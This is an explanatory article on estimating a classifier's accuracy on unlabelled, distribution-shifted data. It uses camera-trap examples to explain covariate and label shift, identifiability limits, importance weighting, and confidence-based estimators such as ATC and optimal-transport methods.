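# Estimating a Model's Accuracy Without Labels: Self-Training Ensembles and Error Detection

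## What does it mean to estimate accuracy without labels?

Estimating accuracy without labels means estimating how often a classifier is right on new data for which nobody has recorded the correct answers. Researchers call this task unsupervised accuracy estimation or, as in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), performance estimation. Error detection is the harder task of identifying which individual answers are wrong.

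Ecologists, for example, use classifiers to name the species in photos from motion-triggered cameras, known as camera traps. They train a classifier on photos from existing cameras and then put up new cameras somewhere else. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such changes, includes 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, each with one of 182 labels, including "empty" for a photo with no animal in it. *WILDS* reports results for a standard image network trained on photos from 243 of the cameras. The network got 82.5% and 75.7% right on two sets of other photos from those cameras, and 62.7% and 71.6% right on two sets from new cameras. Accuracy fell by about 20 points between the first set from the old cameras and the first from the new ones, but by only about 4 between the second sets. An ecologist who had only the old cameras' scores could not have known which drop to expect.

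Some vocabulary will help. The classifier whose accuracy is in question is the *deployed model*, written f. The labelled photos from the old cameras are the *source data*, and the unlabelled photos from the new cameras are the *target data*. A *distribution* describes how often each kind of photo turns up together with each species, and any difference between the source and target distributions is a *distribution shift*. With n target photos x₁ to xₙ, whose true species are y₁ to yₙ, the accuracy of f is

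acc(f) = (number of photos with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n.

The true species exist, of course. Nobody has written them down.

### Why the source score stops working

Developers normally hold some labelled source data out of training and report the model's accuracy on them. This is a sound estimate of future accuracy as long as future data come from the same distribution. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) write in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the estimate is "no longer valid" after a shift. This is because it is an average over a mixture of inputs that the model no longer receives.

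Moving to new cameras changes the lighting, camera angle, background, vegetation, and how common each animal is, all at once. *WILDS* suggests that its network may have partly learned which species go with which locations, a shortcut that helps at the old cameras but causes errors at new ones. New regions can also bring species the model has never seen. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region for these reasons.

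Newer models still have this problem, though it is much smaller in some than in others. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four openly available models on 27,678 photos from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of them from the best model's training data. That model named the species correctly in 90.1% of photos. The other three were correct in 53.0% to 55.6%, and two of them had been trained on the same regional data as the best model. Fergus could measure this only because the photos already had labels, which a park setting up new cameras would not have.

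### Why nobody has the labels

The obvious remedy is to label the target data. For camera traps, someone who can tell the species apart must look through the photos by hand, which *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes as slow, difficult and a severe limit on research. Much of this effort goes to photos with no animal in them. According to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), wind in the trees and other false triggers can account for up to 70% of the photos at a location.

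In other fields the labels arrive, but late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a loan, where a default shows up months after the lending decision, in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay at several days for most card-fraud labels, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical outcomes. By the time the labels arrive, the model has made many more decisions, and if the target distribution keeps changing, the labels are also partly out of date.

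*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that medicine has a further difficulty, because a doctor who acts on the model's recommendation may change the outcome that would have served as the label. One workaround is to have a language model extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and use them as stand-in labels, though these labels also contain mistakes.

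### Two tasks and their scores

*Accuracy estimation* returns one number, an estimate of acc(f) on the target data. Its *estimation error* is the absolute difference between the estimated and true accuracy. If the estimate is 75% and the truth is 70%, the estimation error is 5 percentage points. Researchers usually test a method on many target datasets and report the average estimation error, called the *mean absolute error* (MAE). *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses ten target datasets built from photos from new cameras. The MAE ignores the direction of the error, so a method that is always 5 points too high has the same MAE as one that is always 5 points too low, even though only the overestimates could lead people to keep a failing model.

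*Error detection* returns the set of inputs that the deployed model supposedly gets wrong. An ecologist deciding whether to use the model at a new site may need only the accuracy estimate, but someone who wants to correct the mistakes, or to label those photos and retrain on them, needs the set.

Scoring a flagged set takes two measures. *Precision* is the fraction of flagged inputs that really are errors. *Recall* is the fraction of all errors that the method flagged. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are. (*WILDS* also reports a "macro F1" for species recognition, which gives every species equal weight. That is a different use of the same formula.)

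A flagged set directly gives an accuracy estimate, which is the number of photos the method did not flag divided by n. Suppose the deployed model classifies 1,000 photos from new cameras and gets 300 wrong, so its true accuracy is 70%. Here are three imaginary detectors.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 240 | 120 | 200 |
| False alarms (correct answers flagged) | 60 | 180 | 0 |
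| Errors missed | 60 | 180 | 100 |
| Correct answers not flagged | 640 | 520 | 700 |
| Estimated accuracy | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Estimation error | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Detector B gets the accuracy exactly right, yet most of the photos it flags are fine and it misses most of the errors. The 180 false alarms and the 180 missed errors cancel. In general,

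estimated accuracy − true accuracy = (missed errors − false alarms) / n,

so the estimate depends only on the difference between the two kinds of mistake. Even drawing 300 photos out of a hat would give a perfect accuracy estimate here, with an F1 of about 0.3. Detector C has the same F1 as Detector A and never raises a false alarm, but for that very reason nothing offsets the errors it misses, and its estimate is 10 points too high.

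Chen and colleagues formally define the goal of error detection as keeping the sum of missed errors and false alarms small. The difference between those two numbers is the error in the accuracy estimate. If the sum is small, the difference must be too, so a good enough error detector is always a good accuracy estimator. But the difference can also be small when both numbers are large, so a low estimation error is not evidence that the detector flags the right examples.

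F1 scores from datasets with very different error rates are not comparable. Flagging every photo gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the model's error rate, which in this example results in an F1 of 0.46. On a target set where the model gets 70% of photos wrong, the same useless policy has an F1 of 0.82.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Two special kinds of shift come up throughout the literature. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the label probabilities for each input, p(y|x), stay the same. Garg and colleagues also require that every target input could have occurred in the source data. The running example of Leest and colleagues is a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. Covariate shift occurs there if more customers become inactive but an inactive customer is just as likely to cancel as before.

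Under *label shift*, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. The usual example is pneumonia, which appears in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) and *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023). A clinic trains a model outside the flu season to diagnose pneumonia from symptoms. When the flu season starts, pneumonia still produces the same symptoms but becomes much more common, so a patient with a cough is more likely to have it.

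Label shift can raise or lower accuracy substantially. Suppose the deployed model gets 95% of empty photos right and 70% of photos with an animal. At cameras where 35% of photos are empty, its accuracy is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.70, or about 79%. At a windy site where 70% are empty and the mix of animals is the same, its accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70, or about 88%, even though the model is no better at recognising animals. *WILDS* reports a similar effect, attributing part of the gap between its two new-camera scores to a smaller share of empty photos in the lower-scoring set.

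The two assumptions can hold together. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the case where the input fully determines the label. Often neither holds. Leest and colleagues describe a fault in the streaming service's data pipeline that records many active customers as having no activity. A record of zero activity then no longer means what it did in the source data, even though the customers have not changed. New cameras tend to change both the backgrounds and the animal frequencies, and sometimes introduce new species, so they fit neither definition neatly. This matters because every method relies on some assumption about the shift. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work for all kinds of shift.

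### What the methods are built from

A neural network computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The network's answer is the class with the largest pₖ, and that value is its **confidence**.

A model is **calibrated** if predictions made with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. For example, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. If a model were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, so we could estimate its accuracy without labels. But *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that modern networks tend to be overconfident even on source data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos in 100 classes, confidence and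 accuracy differed by 16.5 percentage points on average.

**Temperature scaling** corrects a model's confidence by dividing every logit by the same number T, chosen on held-out labelled data, before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the model's answers, because the classes keep the same ranking. It cut the calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3, but Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test data came from the same distribution. In an experiment on cloudy satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the calibration error, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after.

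An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. Their predictions can be averaged, put to a vote or compared. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built ensembles of three models for eight image tasks, including camera traps. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members.

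**Pseudo-labels and self-training.** A pseudo-label is a label assigned by an algorithm rather than a person. In ordinary self-training, developers train a model on source data, use it to predict labels for the target data, and retrain it on those predictions as if they were true. They do this to make the model more accurate, so most of the pseudo-labels need to be right. Chen and colleagues' method instead uses self-training to find the deployed model's errors, and it can tolerate wrong pseudo-labels.

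A network's early layers turn a photo into a list of numbers, called its features, and the later layers predict the species from them. **Representation matching** trains the early layers so that source and target photos have similar features overall, in the hope that the later layers will work on both. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) does this by training an added component to tell source features from target features, while training the early layers to make that as hard as possible.

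Matching source and target features goes wrong when the classes change in frequency. If 35% of source photos and 70% of target photos are empty, the two sets of features can match only if half of the empty target photos have features like those of animal photos. Chen and colleagues say this kind of misalignment is why an earlier method that relied on matching did worse on camera-trap photos.

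## Can unlabelled data determine a model's accuracy at all?

Unlabelled data alone cannot determine a model's accuracy. Unlabelled target data show which inputs the model now receives, but its accuracy also depends on which labels go with those inputs, and those labels can change even when the inputs do not. Every estimate therefore needs an assumption about how the source and target differ, and the result can depend heavily on which assumption is chosen.

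### One set of photos, two accuracies

Suppose a camera-trap model receives only one input per photo, which is a if no animal shape is visible and b if one is. Class 0 is an empty photo and class 1 is a photo with an animal. In the source data the two classes are equally common, and a occurs in 90% of empty photos and in the 30% of animal photos where grass hides the animal. The model predicts 0 on a and 1 on b, so it classifies 90% of empty photos and 70% of animal photos correctly, and its source accuracy is 80%.

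At a new site, a makes up 84% of the photos, up from 60% in the source data. Nobody has labelled them.

Under covariate shift, each input has the same label probabilities in the source and target data. Of every 100 source photos, 60 were type a, and 45 of those were empty, so the model is right on 75% of type a photos. It is right on 35 of the 40 type b photos, or 87.5%. Type a makes up 84% of the target photos and type b makes up 16%, so the model's target accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

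Under label shift, each class keeps its distribution of inputs, so the class frequencies must have changed. If a fraction w of the target photos is empty, then 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.84, which gives w = 0.9. The target accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

| Per 100 photos | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, empty (model right) | 45 | 63 | 81 |
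| a, animal (model wrong) | 15 | 21 | 3 |
| b, empty (model wrong) | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| b, animal (model right) | 35 | 14 | 7 |
| Total a | 60 | 84 | 84 |
| Total b | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 88% |

The covariate-shift column could represent a site with thick vegetation, which hides 60% of the animals instead of 30%. The label-shift column could represent a windy site where 90% of the photos are empty. An ecologist without labels gets 84 photos of type a and 16 of type b in both cases, and collecting a million more photos would not help tell them apart.

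If the model is right on a fraction r of the a photos and a fraction s of the b photos, its accuracy is 0.84r + 0.16s. The unlabelled data don't constrain r or s, so without an assumption the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### When the accuracy is identifiable

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available information is compatible with only one value of it. Garg and colleagues asked when target accuracy is identifiable, assuming we know perfectly both the source distribution of inputs and labels, pₛ(x, y), and the target distribution of inputs, pₜ(x). They proved that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if these two distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, allow only one possibility for the target label probabilities pₜ(y|x).

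If we know how likely each label is for each target input, we can calculate any classifier's accuracy on those inputs.

For the other direction, suppose there are two classes, and two different sets of label probabilities, p and p′, both fit everything we know. A classifier can then predict 0 where p makes class 1 more likely than p′ does, and 1 where p makes it less likely. On each of these inputs, its probability of error is higher under p than under p′ by the gap between the two probabilities. On all other inputs p and p′ agree, so its error rate is the same under both. Its overall accuracy is therefore lower under p than under p′, and we can't determine from what we know which of them is true.

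The word "arbitrary" matters because the differences can cancel out for a particular model. In the example above, if r fell by 4 points and s rose by 21, the accuracy would stay the same. So a particular model's accuracy can be identifiable even when the label probabilities are not, but only if we have some reason to believe the differences cancel out.

No method can therefore work for every kind of shift, because a method given the same source data and target inputs must return the same estimate. In the example, the true accuracy may be 77% or 88%, so any estimate is off by at least 5.5 points in one of the two cases.

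Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one per class. In this example, covariate shift and label shift imply different errors for some classifiers. A sign error in the derivation led Garg and colleagues to claim this for every classifier, but the two shifts imply the same error if the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier puts its cut-off halfway between the curves. The corollary still holds, because it only needs the errors to differ for some classifier.

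Estimating a model's accuracy without labels is in general no easier than building a better model, because the best classifier also depends on the missing label probabilities. At the site with thick vegetation, 14 of the 16 b photos contain an animal, so a model should predict 1 on b. At the windy site only 7 of the 16 do, and a model that labelled every photo empty would be right 90% of the time.

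Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proved a related equivalence for two classes. A perfect accuracy estimator that works on any set of inputs can be used to recover the class frequencies. To do this, one splits the target inputs by the model's prediction and estimates its accuracy on each group. The share of inputs that are really class 1 is the accuracy in the group predicted as class 1, and one minus the accuracy in the group predicted as class 0. Averaging the two shares, weighted by group size, gives the frequency of class 1. Moreo also proved the converse, and showed that perfect calibration on the target data is equivalent to both.

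### Importance weighting

Once we have chosen an assumption, *importance weighting* turns it into an estimate. It reuses the labelled source data but counts some examples more heavily than others, so that the weighted data have the same make-up as the target data. In general,

target accuracy = average over source data of w(x, y) × 1[f(x) = y], with w(x, y) = pₜ(x, y) / pₛ(x, y),

where 1[f(x) = y] is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. We cannot calculate this weight without target labels, but each assumption simplifies it:

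- Under covariate shift the label probabilities cancel, leaving w = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x).
- Under label shift the input distributions within each class cancel, leaving w = pₜ(y) / pₛ(y).

Under covariate shift, the a photos in the example have a weight of 0.84/0.60 = 1.4 and the b photos have a weight of 0.16/0.40 = 0.4, so the weighted accuracy is 1.4 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 77%. Under label shift, empty photos have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and animal photos have a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the weighted accuracy is 1.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 88%.

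To estimate accuracy by reweighting under covariate shift, every input that occurs in the target must also be possible in the source. Otherwise, some target inputs have no labelled examples to weight up. Theorists often make stronger assumptions, for example about the *weight ratio*. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) defines this as the smallest value of source probability divided by target probability over a collection of regions of the input space. If it is close to zero, some weights are very large, and a few source examples can determine the estimate.

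The ratio pₜ(x) / pₛ(x) must also be estimated. Moreo describes a calibration method that trains a second classifier, which needs no class labels, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two sets are equally large and this classifier gives an input probability d of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is d / (1 − d). This is difficult for photos because no two are identical. Garg and colleagues note that features h(x) can replace the raw input if they retain all the information about the label and the label probabilities given those features are the same in source and target.

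**What label shift requires.** Every class in the target must also occur in the source, so a new species breaks the method. Here the unknowns are only the class weights, one for each class, and the model's own predictions can supply them. Let C be the table whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of source examples that the model calls class i and that really belong to class j. Let qᵢ be the fraction of target examples that the model calls class i. Label shift implies Cω = q, where ω lists the class weights. In the example this is

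0.45ω₀ + 0.15ω₁ = 0.84
0.05ω₀ + 0.35ω₁ = 0.16

and the solution is ω₀ = 1.8, ω₁ = 0.2. The model need not be calibrated, or even very accurate, but its predictions must distinguish the classes. If it called the same fraction of empty and animal photos "empty", the equations would have no unique solution. Machine-learning researchers know this technique as black-box shift estimation, from the 2018 paper with the pneumonia example. Moreo notes that researchers who estimate class frequencies had already published it in 2008 as "adjusted classify and count".

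### Recent work on inference under label shift

The equations above treat C and q as known, but in practice both are estimated from finite samples. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, studied the effect of ignoring the estimation error. They used the estimated weights to build sets of labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target examples, the sets contained it significantly less often.

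Their remedy is to put a confidence interval around every entry of C and q and keep all the weights compatible with those intervals. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. An earlier method solved the equations step by step using intervals in place of numbers, which lets the uncertainty accumulate. Li and colleagues proved that their intervals are never wider than those from the earlier method. On synthetic data with 200 or more classes, the earlier method's intervals were typically about 1,900 times as wide.

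In *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) estimate averages over the target population, such as target accuracy, including when labels are continuous. Their previous method starts from a guess at the ratio pₜ(y) / pₛ(y). It is consistent even if the guess is wrong (its estimate still approaches the true value as the data grow), but a bad guess makes it very noisy. The new method uses the same procedure to estimate the ratio, and then achieves the lowest possible variance for a broad class of estimators.

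These advances deal with sampling error, which is often the smaller problem. Suppose the ecologist in the example had only 100 target photos, 84 of them a. A 95% interval for the true share of a would be roughly 77% to 91%. If we assume label shift and treat the source figures as exact, the accuracy would be between about 86% and 90%. If we assume covariate shift instead, the estimate is still 77%.

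Li and colleagues also tested their method on driving images, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target, where the label shift assumption probably does not hold. Even with the true class weights, the label sets contained the right answer less than 90% of the time. Using the confidence regions raised this above 90%, but only because their extra width made up for some of the violation. This extra width shrinks as the sample grows, so violating the assumption can do more harm when there is more data.

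### The earlier impossibility theorems

*Domain adaptation* is the task of learning a good classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions guarantee success. They considered three:

1. Covariate shift holds.
2. The source and target inputs have similar distributions, as far as the chosen family of classifiers can tell.
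3. Some classifier in that family has a low error on both source and target.

Assumptions 2 and 3 together are enough. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not, whatever the learning algorithm.

Their simplest construction puts closely spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all of class 0, and the even-numbered points are the target. The two sets look almost the same to a classifier that can only cut the line at a threshold. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point occurs in both sets. But the learner receives the same data whether the even points are all class 0 or all class 1. Its error rates on the target in these two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The data can't determine a given model's accuracy either, since a model that always predicts 0 is 100% accurate on the target in one case and 0% accurate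 in the other.

This seems to break the rule that the source must cover the target. Ben-David and colleagues reply that one can give each missing point a tiny probability in the source, which restores coverage without changing the outcome. Importance weighting is then valid in principle, but a realistic source sample will not contain those points. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. Garg and colleagues' result assumes perfect knowledge of the distributions, so the problem is even harder with finite samples.

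Another pair of cases in the 2010 paper shows that importance weighting can fail badly. The source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while the target inputs all fall in a narrow interval at the top of that range. Source examples in this interval are class 1, but those in an interval twice as wide just below it are class 0. The best threshold classifier for the source gets the wider interval right and the narrow one wrong. If the target labels are also 1, this classifier is always wrong on the target, and retraining on weighted data fixes it. If the target labels are 0, the original classifier is always right, and retraining on weighted data makes it always wrong. The available data are the same in both cases, so importance weighting would estimate the original classifier's accuracy at 0% in both, although its true accuracy in the second is 100%.

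### Choosing an assumption

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. In the camera example, label shift is possible only if a makes up between 30% and 90% of the target photos, so a share of 95% would refute it. Covariate shift is compatible with any share. But passing such a check is weak evidence for an assumption. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues write in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Their method avoids choosing a type by estimating the general weight pₜ(x, y) / pₛ(x, y). This requires some information about target labels, in the form of two small sets of target data with different, known class frequencies.

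Otherwise the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Moreo associates covariate shift with problems where the inputs cause the label, and label shift with problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In animal photos, the animal causes the image, which suggests label shift, but a new camera also changes the background, which breaks the label shift assumption. Specialists can also disagree about which kind of shift has occurred. The developers of one calibration method described a move from balanced classes to a few very common ones as covariate shift, but Moreo argues that label shift describes it better.

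Methods that aren't designed for a specific type of shift still make assumptions about it. Average thresholded confidence, for instance, sets a confidence cut-off on source data and assumes that the share of target examples above it will match the model's accuracy on the target. Critic-based error bounds assume that a trained critic can disagree with the model at least as much as the true labels do. Judging any method therefore requires asking what it assumes about the shift and whether there is reason to believe that assumption for the data at hand.

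## How much does a model's own confidence reveal about its accuracy?

A model's confidence can predict its accuracy to within a few percentage points under many shifts, such as added blur or noise. The prediction can be off by 20 points or more when the target data contains kinds of objects that were absent from the training data. Methods for turning confidence into an accuracy estimate differ in what they assume stays the same between the source and target data.

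### Average confidence and difference of confidences

*Average confidence* (AC) is the simplest method:

estimated accuracy = average over target data of maxₖ pₖ(x).

A model's average confidence equals its accuracy if the model is calibrated on the target, or if overconfidence on some photos happens to cancel underconfidence on others. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to safety classifiers, one verdict at a time. The average calibrated score is an unbiased estimate of how often a verdict is correct as long as the scores are calibrated on current data, but it is not guaranteed to stay unbiased if the data drifts.

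Average confidence (AC) usually overestimates a model's accuracy. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin et al., 2023) explains why. For each photo, AC counts an error of one minus the probability the model gives its own answer. Any other label would give a larger error, because the model's answer is the label with the highest probability. AC is therefore the highest accuracy estimate one can get by comparing the model's probabilities with a set of labels.

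*Difference of confidences* (DoC) starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the drop in confidence:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

DoC corrects for overconfidence only if the model is overconfident by the same number of points on source and target. If overconfidence grows after the shift, DoC's estimate is also too high. Temperature scaling on source data removes most of the difference between DoC and AC, because the formula for DoC reduces to AC when source confidence matches source accuracy.

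### Average thresholded confidence

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), the method Garg and colleagues introduced, uses confidence only to rank the inputs. It has two steps:

1. On held-out source data, choose a cut-off t so that the share of examples with confidence below t equals the model's error rate.
2. Estimate the target accuracy as the share of target examples with confidence of at least t.

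Here are ten source photos and ten target photos, sorted by confidence. Nobody would know the last column in practice.

| Source confidence | Model right? | Target confidence | Model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | 0.97 | yes |
| 0.96 | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| 0.94 | yes | 0.91 | no |
| 0.92 | no | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.82 | yes |
| 0.85 | yes | 0.72 | no |
| 0.80 | yes | 0.68 | yes |
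| 0.70 | no | 0.60 | no |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.52 | no |
| 0.55 | no | 0.45 | no |

The model gets three source photos wrong, so the cut-off must leave three photos below it. Any value between 0.70 and 0.80 works, such as 0.75. Five of the ten target photos are above 0.75, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%, which is correct. The average confidence is 82% on the source photos and 75% on the target photos, so AC estimates 75% and DoC estimates 70 − (82 − 75) = 63%.

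The model can be right on photos below the cut-off and wrong on photos above it. On the source, it is right on the photo at 0.60, which is below the cut-off, and wrong on the photo at 0.92, which is above it, so the two mistakes in ATC's estimate cancel out. The cut-off is chosen to make these two kinds of mistake equally common on the source. ATC assumes they are equally common on the target too, which the unlabeled target data cannot confirm. If the model were also wrong on the target photos at 0.88 and 0.82, its true accuracy would be 30%, but the confidences and all three estimates would stay the same.

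Garg and colleagues tested ATC with both the maximum confidence, as above, and negative entropy, Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. Negative entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. With two classes, both scores rank inputs identically, so they give the same estimate.

### A case where ATC is provably right

Garg and colleagues proved that ATC is consistent in an artificial problem with two classes and two features. The *reliable feature* is spread evenly between γ and c for class 1 and between −c and −γ for class 0, so its sign always matches the class. The *spurious feature* is +1 or −1, and its sign only tends to match the class. In a camera-trap photo, the animal's shape might be the reliable feature and the background the spurious one. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts class 1 if the sum is positive. The further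 the sum is from zero, the higher the confidence.

Let γ = 1 and c = 11, with a weight of 1 on the reliable feature and 3 on the spurious one. When the two features agree, the sum is at least 4 away from zero and the classifier is always right. When they disagree, the spurious feature pulls the sum 3 units the wrong way, so the classifier errs whenever the reliable feature has a size below 3. This covers 2 units of the feature's 10-unit range, or 20% of these examples. If the features disagree in 10% of source examples, the source error is 2%.

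ATC then sets its cut-off where the sum is 1 unit from zero, which puts 2% of source examples below it. In these examples, the features disagree and the reliable feature has a size between 2 and 4. The classifier gets those between 2 and 3 wrong and those between 3 and 4 right. It also gets examples between 1 and 2 wrong, but they are above the cut-off. There are as many missed errors as false alarms.

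If the features disagree in 60% of target examples, the true error rises to 12%, and so does ATC's estimate, because the shift changes only how often the features disagree. Among the examples where they disagree, 20% are still wrong and 20% are still below the cut-off. In simulations of this problem, AC and DoC did not track the falling accuracy.

With a finite sample, the estimate's precision depends on how many source examples break the spurious pattern. If 1,000 of 10,000 source examples break it, Garg and colleagues' bound on the estimation error is about 7 points, with 95% probability.

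The guarantee fails if the reliable feature changes. Suppose its size ranges only from 1 to 3.5 in the target, as if the clearest views of the animals had disappeared. When the features disagree, the classifier is wrong on 2 of the 2.5 units in this range, or 80%, but only 1.5 units, or 60%, are below the cut-off. With disagreement in 60% of examples, the true accuracy is 52% and ATC gives 64%. The narrower range removes some of the false alarms but none of the missed errors, so they no longer cancel. A milder narrowing, to between 1 and 6, would do no harm in this example, because it removes only correct answers that were above the cut-off.

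### The 2022 experiments

Garg and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on source data, applied temperature scaling using held-out source data, and compared estimated accuracy with true accuracy on many target datasets. The synthetic shifts used 19 types of image corruption, each at five strengths. The natural shifts included newly collected photos, satellite images from later years, and product reviews by new customers.

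The experiments also used BREEDS, a benchmark that merges the categories of ImageNet, a large photo collection, into broader classes. This lets researchers test a model on new subpopulations of a familiar class. For example, a model might learn "dog" from golden retrievers and then have to recognise huskies.

The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. The ATC column uses negative entropy. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained models differ.

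| Source data | Target data | AC | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photos | 6.89 | 6.07 | 4.77 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corruptions | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruptions | 13.10 | 10.14 | 9.85 | 4.94 |
| ImageNet | New photos, sketches | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | Corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, by region | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
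| Amazon (product reviews) | New reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Living-17 (BREEDS) | Same subpopulations | 10.46 | 10.14 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17 (BREEDS) | New subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26 (BREEDS) | Same subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26 (BREEDS) | New subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row. Its estimates were off by about 1 to 5 points on the CIFAR, ImageNet, satellite and review data, but by 18 points on Nonliving-26. An estimate that far off is much less useful, because 18 points could separate a model worth deploying from one that is not. The size of the error depends as much on the data as on the method. On the Amazon reviews, even AC was off by only 2.4 points, while disagreement was off by 17.9.

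Temperature scaling cut AC's error on the new ImageNet photos and sketches from 18.13 points to 6.02. It usually helped ATC less, and on the corrupted ImageNet photos it raised the error of ATC with negative entropy from 2.61 points to 4.89.

Another proposed version of DoC fits a line between the confidence drop and accuracy, using labelled target datasets. Garg and colleagues tried this on Living-17, fitting the line on familiar subpopulations and testing it on new ones. It reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without any labelled target data. The relation between confidence and accuracy differed on the new subpopulations, so a line fitted on the familiar ones was of limited help.

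### Using the class frequencies

AC, DoC and ATC all ignore which classes the model predicts. Suppose half of the source photos are empty, and the model calls 8 of 10 photos at a new site empty, with 0.9 confidence in every answer. AC estimates an error of 10%. But if half of the photos at the new site are also empty, the model must have called at least 3 animal photos empty, so its error is at least 30%.

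Lu and colleagues call the difference between the predicted and true class frequencies *pseudo-label shift*. The true error is always at least this large. On corrupted CIFAR photos, error estimates from average confidence (AC) became less accurate as the shift grew.

Their method, *confidence optimal transport* (COT), assumes that the classes are as common in the target as in the source. It works as follows:

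1. Take as many labels as there are target photos, in the class proportions of the source data.
2. Assign one label to each photo. The cost of an assignment is one minus the probability that the model gives to that label.
3. Choose the assignment with the lowest total cost. The average cost is the estimated error.

The example has five "empty" labels and five "animal" labels. Seven photos can get the label the model predicted, at a cost of 0.1 each. The model called the other three photos empty, but they must get an "animal" label, at a cost of 0.9 each. The estimated error is the average cost, (7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9) / 10 = 34%.

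COT's estimated error is never lower than AC's, because AC in effect gives every photo the label the model is most confident in. Lu and colleagues also proved that, if the class frequencies are unchanged, COT's estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift. It therefore cannot be close to zero when the model heavily overpredicts some class.

A variant, COTT, adds a cut-off like ATC's. The cut-off is set so that the share of source examples with costs at or above it equals the source error. COTT then counts the target examples at or above the same cut-off. Counting prevents a few very high costs from dominating the estimate, as they could in an average.

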